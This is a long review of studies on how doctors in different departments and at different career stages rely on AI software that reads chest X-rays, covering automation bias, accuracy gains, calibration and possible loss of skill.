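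The experiment can't show how many of these errors the advice caused, because nobody read the X-rays without it. The scoring also counted any rejection of inaccurate advice as a correct diagnosis, even if the participant's own diagnosis was also wrong. Still, random assignment paired the same X-rays with both accurate and inaccurate advice, so the large difference in diagnostic accuracy must come mostly from the advice.

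Inaccurate advice was especially harmful on two X-rays that involved known blind spots, the area behind the heart and the tops of the lungs. Doctors who didn't know to check those places were unlikely to catch the error. The suggested time for the whole survey was only 10 to 15 minutes, and 72% of participants were between 25 and 34 years old. Gaube and colleagues grouped internal medicine with emergency medicine, so their results compare radiologists with other doctors but don't show whether reliance differs between emergency departments and wards.

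### Consulting the AI and deferring to it

Participants in that experiment received the advice whether or not they wanted it, but doctors in a hospital may have to choose to look at it. An AI's influence on a department therefore depends on the share of X-rays for which doctors consult it and how often it then changes their reading.

Shin and colleagues found that radiologists at Yongin Severance Hospital consulted the AI on a much larger share of chest X-rays than other clinicians did. By their own estimates, radiologists consulted it on an average of 82.5% of chest X-rays in July 2021 and other clinicians on 45.9%, with medians of 100% and 30%. The two groups reported almost the same trust in the AI, 66.5 out of 100 for radiologists and 64.9 for other clinicians. Their average ratings of how far they changed their readings after looking at it were 15.9 for radiologists and 20.9 for other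 clinicians, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

As a rough illustration, if those last answers were shares of the X-rays on which doctors had consulted the AI, radiologists would change about 13 readings in every 100 X-rays and clinicians about 10. Radiologists would defer to the AI in a smaller share of the cases where they consulted it, but they would change more readings overall because they consulted it much more often. This calculation can't be treated as a finding, because the survey question was vague and only 13 radiologists completed the survey, compared with 78 clinicians.

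The radiologists had several reasons to check the AI analysis more often than the clinicians did. The hospital expected each radiologist to read at least 500 X-rays a month, and only one specialised in chest imaging. All 13 said they consulted the AI to lower the risk of missing something, as did 71% of the clinicians. Nearly half of the radiologists said checking it had become routine, compared with a quarter of the clinicians. Training may matter too, since 93% of the radiologists had some education in AI, compared with 28% of the clinicians.

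Clinicians may also rely on the AI in a way that these questions don't measure. Both groups thought that it had reduced requests for a radiologist to read an X-ray, and radiologists perceived the larger fall. A ward doctor who decides not to call a radiologist after seeing a clear AI result has relied on the AI without changing a reading.

Respondents ranked the emergency room as the setting where the AI was most useful, followed by outpatient clinics, inpatient wards and intensive care. Shin and colleagues think the emergency room came first because decisions there can't wait for a radiologist. The ranking is based on opinions about each setting, not on how clinicians there used the AI. Many clinicians treated patients in more than one setting, and the published results don't break down their answers by department.

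### Emergency and acute care

Reader studies suggest that doctors outside radiology have the most to gain from AI, because they miss more without it. *Evaluation of the impact of artificial intelligence-assisted image interpretation* (Novak et al., 2024) tested 18 frontline clinicians from six specialties at four English hospitals. Each looked for pneumothorax on 395 chest X-rays, first without AI and then, after a break, with the output of a commercial program. Two chest radiologists set the reference standard, and a third settled their disagreements.

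With AI, the clinicians' average sensitivity rose from 66.8% to 78.1%, or from about 126 to about 148 of the 189 X-rays with a pneumothorax. They didn't achieve this just by calling more X-rays positive, because specificity also rose slightly, from 93.9% to 95.8%, although that change could be due to chance. Reading took no longer overall, and the most junior readers improved most. The published summary doesn't include how often the program misled clinicians.

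In *Nonradiology Health Care Professionals Significantly Benefit From AI Assistance*, Rudolph, Huemmer and colleagues (2024) compared how trainees from different departments read the same 563 X-rays from the emergency units of a Munich university hospital. Three radiology residents and three residents from cardiology, gastroenterology and trauma surgery, all with emergency experience, rated their suspicion of four findings on a five-point scale. About 12 months later, the residents repeated the task with AI marks and confidence values from 4 to 10.

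The researchers summed the three readers' scores in each group and calculated an AUC for the total. These results use the most sensitive of their four reference standards, which counted a finding as present if at least two of three senior radiologists suspected it at all.

| Finding | AI alone | Other residents without AI | Other residents with AI | Radiology residents without AI | Radiology residents with AI |
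|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 0.971 | 0.846 | 0.974 | 0.973 | 0.990 |
| Fluid around the lung | 0.980 | 0.855 | 0.949 | 0.968 | 0.989 |
| Possible pneumonia | 0.925 | 0.836 | 0.925 | 0.927 | 0.937 |
| Nodules | 0.938 | 0.723 | 0.890 | 0.797 | 0.860 |

The non-radiology residents improved significantly on every finding, and their accuracy on pneumothorax and pneumonia almost exactly matched the AI's. This would happen if they largely adopted its answers, although equal scores don't prove that they made the same decisions. The radiology residents did better with the AI than it did alone on three of the four findings, so they must have contributed some judgment of their own. They may have relied on that judgment too much for nodules, where they scored only 0.860 with the AI's help, below both the AI alone (0.938) and the residents from other departments.

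Part of the apparent gain may come from the reference standard, because Rudolph and colleagues used the senior radiologists' AI-assisted readings to decide which answers were correct. If an AI error misled those radiologists, a resident who accepted the same error would have been marked correct. Practice may also have helped, because all the readers, including the senior radiologists, used AI the second time they read the images. Siemens Healthineers funded the research and employed three of its authors.

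The paper's best-known result, a 30% gain in sensitivity for pneumothorax, is a relative increase, from 71.4% to 92.8%. The researchers fitted smooth curves to the ratings and compared sensitivity at points with the same specificity, so the result assumes that the non-radiology residents raised no more false alarms with AI than without. In practice, an emergency doctor has to make a yes-or-no decision and may well be more willing to call a finding positive when the AI has marked it. Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge that less experienced doctors might accept the AI's false positives uncritically, but their analysis can't measure how often this happened.

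Readers in both studies worked from stored images, so emergency doctors lacked their usual advantage of being able to examine the patient. Rudolph and colleagues' readers also had no clinical information or earlier X-rays. The results therefore show how these doctors read X-rays, which is only part of how they reach a diagnosis. A 2025 experiment also looked at management, and The Medical Republic's *AI boosts emergency doctors’ accuracy on chest x-rays* reports improvements in both diagnosis and management.

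### Intensive care

Critically ill patients usually lie on their backs for X-rays, which makes a pneumothorax harder to find. In a standing patient, the air rises to the top of the chest and leaves a visible line at the edge of the lung, but when the patient is lying down, much of it collects at the front and near the base, where it may leave no clear edge.

In *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, Nakamura, Wada and colleagues (2026) studied such X-rays at the University of Tokyo Hospital. Their reference standard was a CT scan taken within six hours of the X-ray, which is much stronger than a second opinion on the same image. They counted each side of the chest separately, which gave them 114 sides with a pneumothorax and 340 without.

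The AI alone detected pneumothorax with a sensitivity of 61.0% and a specificity of 94.3%. It found 97.4% of pneumothoraces with more than 35 mm of air at the widest point on CT, but only 44.9% of smaller ones. It detected 69.5% of air collections in the upper part of the lung and 37.5% in the lower part. If the patient lay twisted to one side, the odds that the AI detected a pneumothorax were 84% lower, after allowing for its size and other factors. Many of the AI's 19 false alarms had causes that also mislead doctors. Skin folds caused 10 of them, and others came from medical devices outside the body, or from air trapped under the skin or in damaged lung tissue.

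Six intensivists (three specialists and three residents) then read selections of these X-rays. For each image, they recorded an answer, saw the AI's heat map immediately afterwards and gave a final answer. None of them saw clinical data.

| Measure | Residents, before AI | Residents, after AI | Specialists, before AI | Specialists, after AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all pneumothoraces | 46.8% | 57.3% | 65.6% | 68.0% |
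| Sensitivity, large pneumothoraces | 71.4% | 88.9% | 94.4% | 97.2% |
| Specificity | 96.7% | 96.2% | 90.9% | 95.6% |

The residents used the AI to find cases they had missed, while the specialists used it to correct false positives. The residents' gains in sensitivity and the specialists' gain in specificity were statistically significant, but the specialists' small gains in sensitivity were not. The specialists' result differs from that of the experiment with veterinary radiologists, who almost never dropped a finding because the AI hadn't flagged it. The Tokyo hospital had used this software since April 2023, so its staff may have learned how reliable it was when it marked nothing on an image.

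An image the AI leaves unmarked is good evidence against a large pneumothorax but weak evidence against a small one. Based on the published figures, the likelihood ratio for an unmarked image is about 0.03 for a large pneumothorax, which cuts the odds to about one thirty-sixth of their previous value, and about 0.41 for a pneumothorax of any size. The estimate for large ones is uncertain because there were few of them. An intensivist who treats a blank heat map as an all-clear would over-rely on it for small pneumothoraces, which can grow when a ventilator pushes air into the lungs.

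The AI missed only one large pneumothorax in the whole study, but residents using it still missed 11% of the large ones in the X-rays they read. They probably dismissed or misunderstood some correct heat maps. The software highlights nodules, pneumonia and pneumothorax in the same colours without naming the finding, so a resident could accept that something was wrong and still choose the wrong disease. Ultrasound, which detects pneumothorax better than a supine X-ray does, was not available in the experiment, but at the bedside an intensivist could use it to check a suspicious area and correct the AI.

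### Reporting radiographers

Studies of AI have often left out reporting radiographers, who work alongside radiologists in Britain. The Health Research Authority's *Automation-bias in CXR reporting* describes a Welsh study designed to compare the two professions. Radiologists and reporting radiographers with varying experience look for lung nodules on the same set of chest X-rays, first without AI and then with the output of commercial software. The researchers planned to use realistic images of varying quality and to measure how the AI, including its wrong answers, affects decisions and confidence. Because participants answer before seeing the AI's output, the researchers can distinguish those who change their answer to match it from those who already agreed.

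According to Allsup (2026), in *The impact on human factors and workforce*, the lead researcher was still writing two papers on the study in June 2026, and the results had not yet appeared. Allsup says that clinicians' responses to AI vary with experience, context and individual practice, but gives no figures, so it isn't yet clear whether radiographers or radiologists show more automation bias.

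The other evidence on radiographers is indirect. AuntMinnie's *U.K. radiographers need boost to explain AI to patients* describes a 2021 survey of 86 UK reporting radiographers, in which trust in AI averaged 5.28 out of 10 and only 10.5% used it in their reporting. *Artificial intelligence and radiographer preliminary image evaluation* cites research in which reporting radiographers said they would be more certain if an AI agreed with them and would seek a second opinion if it disagreed. If they act this way, the AI's errors will do most harm when the radiographer makes the same error, because the radiographer will then have no disagreement to prompt a second opinion.

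In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues observed behaviour instead of asking about it, but they used X-rays of bones. Student and qualified radiographers gave a diagnosis, then saw a heat map and an AI verdict with a confidence figure. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. The sizes of these effects may not be the same for chest X-rays, because a faint lung nodule looks very different from a fracture.

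### Separating the department from its doctors and patients

Departments may differ in how much their doctors rely on AI mainly because the doctors differ in expertise. In a hypothetical hospital, every doctor switches to the AI's answer in 50% of the disagreements where they are unsure and 10% of those where they are confident. Emergency doctors are unsure in 60% of their disagreements with the AI, and radiologists in 20%. Emergency doctors will then switch in 34% of disagreements and radiologists in 18%, entirely because radiologists' expertise makes them unsure less often.

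Expertise also varies within a department. Of the 231 emergency care physicians in Türkiye surveyed in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (2026), just over half were general practitioners and fewer than a quarter were emergency medicine specialists. Another country's emergency departments may have mostly specialists, so a result from one country may not hold in the other.

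The mix of patients changes how much reliance is appropriate. If the Tokyo software had the same sensitivity and specificity everywhere, about 78% of its alerts would be correct where a quarter of the chest sides have a pneumothorax, as in that study, but only about 18% would be correct in a clinic where 2% do. A doctor who accepted half the alerts would be too sceptical in the first setting and too trusting in the second. The software's accuracy would also change, since clinic patients can usually stand up and hold still.

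Reliance on AI may also depend on staffing. Emergency doctors may follow an AI closely at 3 a.m. because no radiologist is on duty, but might call one at midday. In reader studies, everyone works alone at a screen. This makes the comparison between departments fair, but it also leaves out differences in access to a radiologist, which may explain how departments use AI in practice.

A better study would give radiologists, emergency doctors, intensivists and ward doctors the same X-rays and the same AI results, some of them wrong, and record each doctor's answer before and after the AI result appears. It would compare doctors with similar unaided accuracy and confidence, so that expertise could not explain the gap between departments. It would also randomly vary conditions that usually differ between departments, such as a time limit, details from an examination, or the promise of a radiologist's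 report within the hour. If emergency doctors still changed their answers more often than equally skilled radiologists under the same conditions, something about their specialty would probably be responsible. If the gap closed when a report was promised, staffing would be the better explanation.

Trials in working hospitals could then test whether the pattern holds with real patients. Tsai, Chu and colleagues (2025) published the plan for a cluster-randomised trial in emergency and critical care, using software that detects pneumothorax and misplaced breathing and feeding tubes. The trial assigns whole groups, rather than individual patients, to have the AI or not. Randomisation can make the groups with and without AI comparable, but it cannot do the same for emergency and intensive care patients, because their medical needs determine where they are treated. Explaining a difference between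 the two settings, even a large one, would therefore still require the matched experiment.

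## Differences by career stage

A first-year trainee might be expected to rely on AI analysis of chest X-rays more than a consultant in the same department with 20 years' experience. Relying more could mean that the AI improves the trainee's accuracy more, that the trainee follows it more often when it is wrong, or that the trainee looks at it more often. Each of these needs to be measured separately, and the results may differ.

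### How a large gain can accompany more errors

In an invented example, a junior and a senior doctor read the same 100 chest X-rays and decide whether each shows disease. The AI is right on 85 of them.

| | Junior | Senior |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without AI | 65 | 85 |
| Doctor wrong, AI right | 25 | 8 |
| Share of these on which the doctor switches | 70% | 40% |
| Doctor right, AI wrong | 5 | 8 |
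| Share of these on which the doctor switches | 60% | 30% |
| Net change in correct readings | +14.5 | +0.8 |

The junior's net change is 25 × 70% − 5 × 60% = 14.5, and the senior's is 8 × 40% − 8 × 30% = 0.8. The junior gains far more from the AI but is also twice as likely to give up a correct answer when the AI contradicts it (60% versus 30%).

Much of the junior's gain comes from having more mistakes to correct. If the junior switched only as often as the senior does, the gain would still be 8.5 readings. If the senior switched as often as the junior, the senior's gain would stay at 0.8, because the extra corrections and extra mistakes would cancel out. A large improvement in accuracy therefore doesn't show that a doctor is good at using AI.

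### Whose accuracy improves most

Junior readers often gain more from AI than senior readers do when the comparison includes people who have only just started reading X-rays. *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* (Ho, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 readers, in six groups of three, from one hospital in Kaohsiung, Taiwan. Each reader rated 125 chest X-rays for pneumothorax on a five-point scale, first without AI and then, a month later, with a commercial program's heat map and score visible from the start. Pneumothorax was present in 52 of the X-rays, and the researchers had deliberately included many X-rays with skin folds.

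| Readers | AUC without AI | AUC with AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified radiologists | 0.908 | 0.933 | 0.025 |
| Radiology residents, fourth year | 0.850 | 0.889 | 0.039 |
| Radiology residents, first or second year | 0.777 | 0.864 | 0.087 |
| Recent medical graduates in general training | 0.711 | 0.832 | 0.121 |
| Radiographers, more than five years' experience | 0.840 | 0.879 | 0.039 |
| Radiographers, less than one year's experience | 0.607 | 0.837 | 0.230 |

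Every group improved with AI, and the groups that started lowest improved most. The newest radiographers were not far above chance without AI, but with it they performed about as well as the recent medical graduates. When the researchers grouped the readers into a junior and a senior half, AI raised accuracy more in the junior half, by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.03). On X-rays with skin folds, for example, the juniors' false-positive rate fell from 5% to 2%, while the seniors' stayed at 1%.

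Inexperienced readers can also under-rely on AI. The AI alone had an AUC of 0.965, higher than any group achieved with its help, so most of the juniors would have gained even more by accepting its scores outright than by combining them with their own judgment. On one X-ray with a misleading skin fold, some of the new radiographers still insisted there was a pneumothorax after seeing the AI result.

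Everyone read with AI in the second session, so practice may explain part of the improvement. If beginners learn most from a first pass through 125 X-rays, practice would also make the difference between junior and senior gains look larger. With only three people in each group, one unusual reader could shift a group's result. Still, the pattern fits two chest X-ray experiments from other hospitals. The most junior frontline clinicians improved most in the pneumothorax test at four English hospitals. In Khoobi and colleagues' experiment in Aachen, novices caught up with more experienced trainees once AI filled in their report template.

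The gap largely disappears among qualified radiologists. *Deep Learning for Chest X-ray Diagnosis* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports on a competition for 111 radiologists at a provincial meeting in China. Each radiologist checked 50 chest X-rays for 14 signs without AI, then a different 50 with it. The maximum score on each set was 700.

| Radiologists | Number | Median score without AI | Median score with AI | Gain |
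|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 6 years' experience | 50 | 593 | 613 | 20 |
| 6 to 14 years | 32 | 597 | 622 | 25 |
| 15 years or more | 29 | 599 | 616 | 17 |

The middle group gained most, but the three gains are close. The paper lists the youngest group's gain as not statistically significant. This looks like a mistake, because three-quarters of that group scored 595 or less without AI, and three-quarters scored about 608 or more with it. The two sets contained different X-rays, so some of the improvement in every group may be due to the second set being easier. This matters less when comparing the groups, since all the radiologists read the same two sets.

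Experienced radiologists in the competition also spent longer than junior ones on the X-rays that came with AI results. The most senior group took a median of 2,062 seconds for 50 images and the most junior took 1,771, a difference of about six seconds per image. Without AI, the two groups had taken about the same time. The seniors may have checked the AI's marks more carefully, although Guo and colleagues didn't test this.

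The middle group also gained the most in at least one study of another type of scan. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, an experiment in Singapore with breast X-rays, AI raised the sensitivity of junior residents by 4.7 percentage points and that of senior residents by 8.7. Consultants gained 2.0 points, which could be due to chance. Senior residents may have gained the most because a reader needs some skill to recognise a correct suggestion, while consultants have fewer misses left to fix.

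Less experienced radiologists don't always benefit from AI. In a Munich test of four commercial chest X-ray programs, reported by EMJ, the five radiologists had one to six years' experience, and none of the programs consistently made them more accurate.

Comparisons of junior and senior readers across studies are unreliable. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a review of lung nodule detection on CT, gives average sensitivity gains of 17.4% for junior readers and 11% for senior ones, but warns against treating the difference as real. The senior figure comes from a single study, and the studies defined "junior" differently. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a review of several kinds of scan, found that less experienced readers gained more in several studies, but many of the experience groups contained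 only one reader.

### Who follows wrong advice most

The most direct comparisons of how wrong advice affects people at different career stages used images other than chest X-rays. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues tested 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones on X-rays of bones in the arm and hand. The AI had performed well on its original test images but was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations in this experiment. Each participant assessed three examinations, first unaided, then with a heat map, and finally with the AI's diagnosis.

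| | Students | Qualified radiographers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before seeing the AI | 49.9% | 57.4% |
| Change when the AI was right, points | +13.0 | +14.7 |
| Change when the AI was wrong, points | −9.6 | −4.3 |
| Overall change, points | +4.4 | +7.5 |
| Said the AI verdict had changed their mind | 32.7% | 19.3% |

Wrong advice lowered accuracy more than twice as much for the students as for the qualified radiographers. Correct advice helped both groups about equally, so the students gained less overall even though they had more mistakes to correct. This is the reverse of the pattern in Taiwan. The students changed their minds more often, but the extra changes didn't make them more accurate.

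The difference between falls of 9.6 and 4.3 points is uncertain because only 53 final answers from students and 39 from qualified radiographers were for examinations that the AI got wrong. Participants also used their own devices, and more than 40% viewed the X-rays on a phone. The difference in how often participants said they had changed their minds is more certain, since it was statistically significant for both the heat map and the verdict.

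*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern among 27 radiologists reading mammograms (breast X-rays). The radiologists rated how suspicious each mammogram looked on a standard scale, BI-RADS, after seeing a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct so that the system would seem credible, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

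| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were correct, radiologists in all three experience groups performed almost equally. When the suggestions were wrong, more experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced chose the right category less than half the time. The inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow suggestions that overstated how suspicious a mammogram was.

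The gap between the two columns overstates how far the AI changed the radiologists' minds. The radiologists saw a suggestion with every mammogram, so some may have chosen the wrong category on their own. In *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez points out that the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and that mistakes in the experiment harmed no patients. Sánchez concludes that the experiment shows radiologists at every level are susceptible to bad advice, but can't show how often such advice misleads them in real screening.

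A small experiment with brain scans comes closer to isolating the AI's influence, because nine readers assessed the same scans with and without it. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery, on some scans. Inexperienced readers rated those scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14. For very experienced readers, it was 19 both times.

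On chest X-rays, trainees appear to resist the AI when its errors are large enough. In *Upskilling or deskilling?* (Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues, 2025), eight radiology residents in Brescia, Italy, scored how severely COVID-19 had affected patients' lungs, on a scale from 0 to 18. Expert radiologists had agreed that an error of up to two points was acceptable. When the AI's error was slightly larger than that, the residents' errors grew almost as fast as the AI's. Once the AI was wrong by more than three points, their errors largely stopped growing and averaged just under three points.

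Savardi and colleagues split these results by year of training. Once the AI's error exceeded three points, third-year residents' errors stayed roughly level as the AI's grew, and first-year residents' errors fell slightly. This gives some reason to doubt that beginners accept whatever the AI suggests, but with only four residents in each year, it doesn't show that they are better at spotting bad advice. A severity score that is far too high is easier to notice than a nodule the AI has missed, so the same residents might be less resistant to bad advice in a different task.

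### Who consults the AI most

For one set of 50 X-rays, Savardi and colleagues also let the residents choose when to use the AI, hiding its severity scores until a resident clicked a button. The residents clicked it for 70% of the X-rays, more often when the disease was mild or moderate than when it was severe. They mostly wanted feedback, such as a second opinion or a comparison with their own score. The next most common reason was tiredness.

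The experiment included no senior doctors, so the 70% figure can't show whether trainees consult AI more than consultants do. The survey at Yongin Severance Hospital compared radiologists with other clinicians, not doctors at different career stages. Its radiologists consulted the AI on most of their chest X-rays, partly to guard against misses and partly out of routine, which suggests that specialists with heavy workloads may look at AI results at least as often as trainees. A hospital could use its usage logs to compare doctors of different grades, provided they worked the same shifts. Otherwise, trainees who work more nights might seem to rely on AI because of their career stage, when they actually use it because no consultant is there to ask.

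Clinicians who check the AI often may still rarely defer to it. For example, a resident who forms an opinion on every X-ray and then checks it against the AI may change few answers, while a consultant who opens the AI result only for the hardest cases may adopt it nearly every time.

### Experience as a predictor of benefit

Experience may not reliably predict which radiologists benefit from AI on chest X-rays. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues analysed 140 of the radiologists in the Collab-CXR dataset, who gave probabilities for 15 findings with and without AI. They measured each radiologist's error as the distance between their probability and the expert panel's, and the benefit of AI as how much it reduced that error.

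The effect of AI varied widely among the radiologists, from an average improvement of 1.4 percentage points across all findings to an average worsening of 1.3. After the researchers allowed for chance variation, the half who benefited most still improved by about 0.5 points, while the other half got worse by about 0.4.

Yu and colleagues then used three characteristics to predict which radiologists would benefit from AI: whether they had more than six years' experience (the median), whether they specialised in chest imaging, and whether they had used AI tools before. None reliably predicted the benefit, alone or together. When all three were combined, the radiologists predicted to benefit more improved by 0.07 points, and those predicted to benefit less improved by 0.09. The result was the same when the researchers used AUC instead of probability error.

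### Regression to the mean

Comparing radiologists' errors with and without AI can make their skill without AI seem a better predictor of AI's effect than years of experience, even when the AI has no effect. Suppose two equally good radiologists each average 10 errors per 100 X-rays. In a session without AI, by chance, one makes 14 errors and the other makes six. They then read with an AI that has no effect, and both make about 10. The AI appears to have corrected about four errors for the apparently weaker radiologist and caused about four for the apparently stronger one.

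Statisticians call this regression to the mean: an unusually good or bad result tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. It distorts the comparison because the same luck enters both measurements. If a radiologist's true error rate is s and the effect of luck in the unaided session is e, then:

measured error without AI = s + e

measured benefit of AI = (s + e) − error with AI

A large e raises both the measured error and the measured benefit, so the two will rise together even if true skill doesn't affect who benefits.

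Split sampling solves this by estimating a radiologist's skill from one group of patients' X-rays and the benefit of AI from a different group's. Chance errors in the two estimates are then unrelated. The skill estimate still contains some chance error, which makes any real relationship between skill and benefit look weaker than it is, so Yu and colleagues also corrected for that.

When unaided error and the benefit from AI were measured on the same patients, each extra point of error seemed to bring about 0.3 points of extra benefit, a highly significant result. The relationship was no longer statistically significant with split sampling, which uses different patients for each measurement. Radiologists who did better without AI also generally did better with it.

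Regression to the mean can't easily explain the result from Taiwan, because Ho and colleagues grouped readers by job and experience. A radiologist who had a bad first session might score lower but would stay in the same group.

### Accuracy and confidence together

A doctor who makes many mistakes will benefit from AI only if they know when to defer to it. Martin therefore considered both accuracy and calibration, the match between a person's confidence and their accuracy, in a reanalysis of all 227 Collab-CXR radiologists published in November 2026. A radiologist who is 95% confident on average but right on only 90% of answers has a gap of five percentage points, and a smaller gap means better calibration.

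Martin adapted split sampling to this dataset. When measuring the benefit of AI on each patient, Martin calculated the radiologist's accuracy and calibration only from their unaided readings of other patients. Martin then expressed both traits in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the radiologists varied, to compare how strongly each trait was associated with benefit.

When Martin considered accuracy alone, radiologists who were one standard deviation more accurate gained 0.34 percentage points less from the AI, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052). Adding calibration to the model doubled the difference to 0.69 points and made it significant. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained 0.49 points more.

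Martin's figures imply that a radiologist who was one standard deviation more accurate was also about 0.7 standard deviations better calibrated. More accurate radiologists had fewer mistakes for the AI to correct but a better sense of when they might be wrong. These opposing influences partly cancel out in an analysis of accuracy alone, which may be one reason Yu and colleagues found no clear relationship.

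These differences are small in absolute terms but large compared with the average gain from AI, which was only 0.52 points. By a rough calculation from the model, a radiologist one standard deviation below average in accuracy and one standard deviation above average in calibration would gain about 1.7 points from AI, while a radiologist with the opposite traits would lose about 0.7 points.

The calibration result is less secure than the accuracy result. It was no longer significant when Martin used two other measures of confidence, or when the analysis included only readings with a clinical history. In a subset of 140 radiologists meant to match the group Yu and colleagues studied, neither association was significant, although both pointed in the same direction as before. These results are associations, so they don't show that teaching radiologists to judge their own confidence better would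 increase the benefit of AI.

Martin also measured accuracy and confidence, not years of experience. A consultant who mostly reads brain scans may be less accurate on chest X-rays than a third-year resident who reads them daily, and a cautious trainee may be better calibrated than either.

### Why the results differ

The studies covered very different ranges of experience. Ho and colleagues tested groups whose AUCs without AI ranged from 0.607 to 0.908, because some readers had barely started work. Yu and colleagues studied only radiologists, half of whom had more than six years' experience. Without AI, the most junior radiologists in the Chinese competition scored only six points out of 700 below the most senior, which left little gap for AI to close. Experience may matter much more in the first few years than it does later.

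The choice of outcome measure may explain some of the difference between Martin's result and that of Yu and colleagues. If a radiologist raises their estimated probability of pneumonia from 60% to 80% for a patient whom the experts considered almost certain to have it, their probability error falls by 20 percentage points. Martin's measure would not change, because both estimates count as "yes".

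Results also depend on how often the AI is wrong, because a tendency to follow bad advice matters less when the AI rarely gives it. The program in Taiwan was more accurate than nearly all the readers, so a beginner who followed it usually did well. The AI in Rainey and colleagues' study was wrong on nine of 21 examinations, and Dratsch and colleagues supplied 40 suggestions, of which 12 were wrong.

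A poor AI could even do more harm to the senior than to the junior, although the senior is harder to mislead. Suppose the invented junior and senior keep the same switch rates but use an AI that is right on only 55 of the 100 X-rays. The junior might have 15 mistakes that the AI could correct and 25 right answers that it could spoil, for a net change of 15 × 70% − 25 × 60% = −4.5 right answers. The senior might have six mistakes to correct and 36 right answers to spoil, for a net change of 6 × 40% − 36 × 30% = −8.4. The senior is half as likely as the junior to accept bad advice but has more right answers to lose.

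In the data that Yu and colleagues analysed, the AI's accuracy on a given reading predicted its effect much better than the radiologist's experience did. When the AI's probability was within 20 points of the experts', radiologists' average error fell by 0.7 points. When it was more than 80 points away, their error rose by 16.8 points, although such mistakes were rare. The researchers suggest that a hospital could test each radiologist's response to an AI on a sample of X-rays before deciding who should use it, because it can't tell from a CV who will benefit.

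### Learning to read X-rays with AI

An AI that improves a trainee's readings now might leave the trainee less skilled in five years. Trainees who have always had the suspicious areas marked for them may never learn to search an unmarked image, and may then be unable to tell when the AI is wrong. A study could test this by having one group of trainees practise with AI and another without it, then comparing the two groups on new X-rays with the AI switched off.

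The available evidence does not show that practice with AI alone teaches people to read chest X-rays. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education*, a 2025 review, describes an experiment by Dao and colleagues in which medical students who used an AI assistant read chest X-rays no better than a control group, although they found the assistant easy to use and thought it had educational value. They had practised on only 15 X-rays, which may have been too few to help or harm their performance.

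The same review describes a more successful experiment by Cheng and colleagues, in which students who trained with AI became significantly better at finding hip fractures. Those with the lowest initial scores improved most. The students practised on 100 cases and made only one yes-or-no decision about each. A chest X-ray can show many different abnormalities, and the chest program was less accurate, so students probably learned less from its feedback.

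*Artificial intelligence in radiology education* reports an experiment in which 12 radiology residents learned to classify breast lesions on ultrasound. Those who practiced with AI later scored 52 on average, close to the 54 of those taught by an expert and well above the 38 of those who studied privately. The groups were tiny, and an expert can explain why an answer is wrong, which may matter more for a chest X-ray with several overlapping shadows.

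The Brescia experiment shows why better performance with AI isn't evidence of learning. With AI, the eight residents' scores became more accurate, and the residents agreed more closely as they received more support. A measure of agreement, on which 1 is perfect, rose from 0.67 without AI to 0.81 when the AI's scores were always visible. But agreement would rise if the residents all adjusted their scores toward the AI's, whether or not they had learned anything, and the experiment didn't test them later without AI.

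The order in which trainees see the image and the AI result probably affects what they learn. Residents who commit to an answer first have to search the image themselves and can then discover what they missed, while those who see the AI's marks from the start get less practice at searching. In Aachen, novices whose template already contained the AI's entries looked at the X-ray for about half as long as they did with an empty template. Most of the Brescia residents said that in clinical practice they would prefer to see the AI result only after forming their own view.

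The AI's answer is a weak form of feedback because it may be wrong. A trainee who treats it as the correct answer will learn its mistakes, such as mistaking certain skin folds for pneumothorax. A later CT scan or a consultant's explanation would let the trainee learn from the AI's errors as well as their own.

### Loss of skill among experienced doctors

Experienced doctors know how to search an image, but they may do it less well after years of relying on AI prompts. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel, so it is only indirect evidence about chest X-rays. Sánchez looked for studies of how well doctors perform without AI after getting used to it, and found only one direct study, by Budzyń and colleagues.

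One study followed 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help detect adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The analysis included only colonoscopies done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of 648 procedures in the three months afterwards. The fall of six percentage points was statistically significant, with a plausible range of about two to 10 points.

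Sánchez treats this as an early warning, not as proof that AI erodes skill. The centres didn't randomly decide when to introduce AI, and the patients who had a colonoscopy without it may have differed between the two periods. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over years. The doctors may have kept their ability but paid less attention because they had become used to a system that would alert them. If so, a reminder or a few sessions without AI might restore their performance.

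The effect could be larger or smaller for X-rays than for colonoscopy. During a colonoscopy, the doctor has to steer the camera while searching a moving picture, and can't return to a missed growth once the procedure is over. A radiologist reads a still image and can look at it again. But radiologists read far more images in a day, often under time pressure, so they have more opportunities to develop a habit of checking only the areas the AI has marked.

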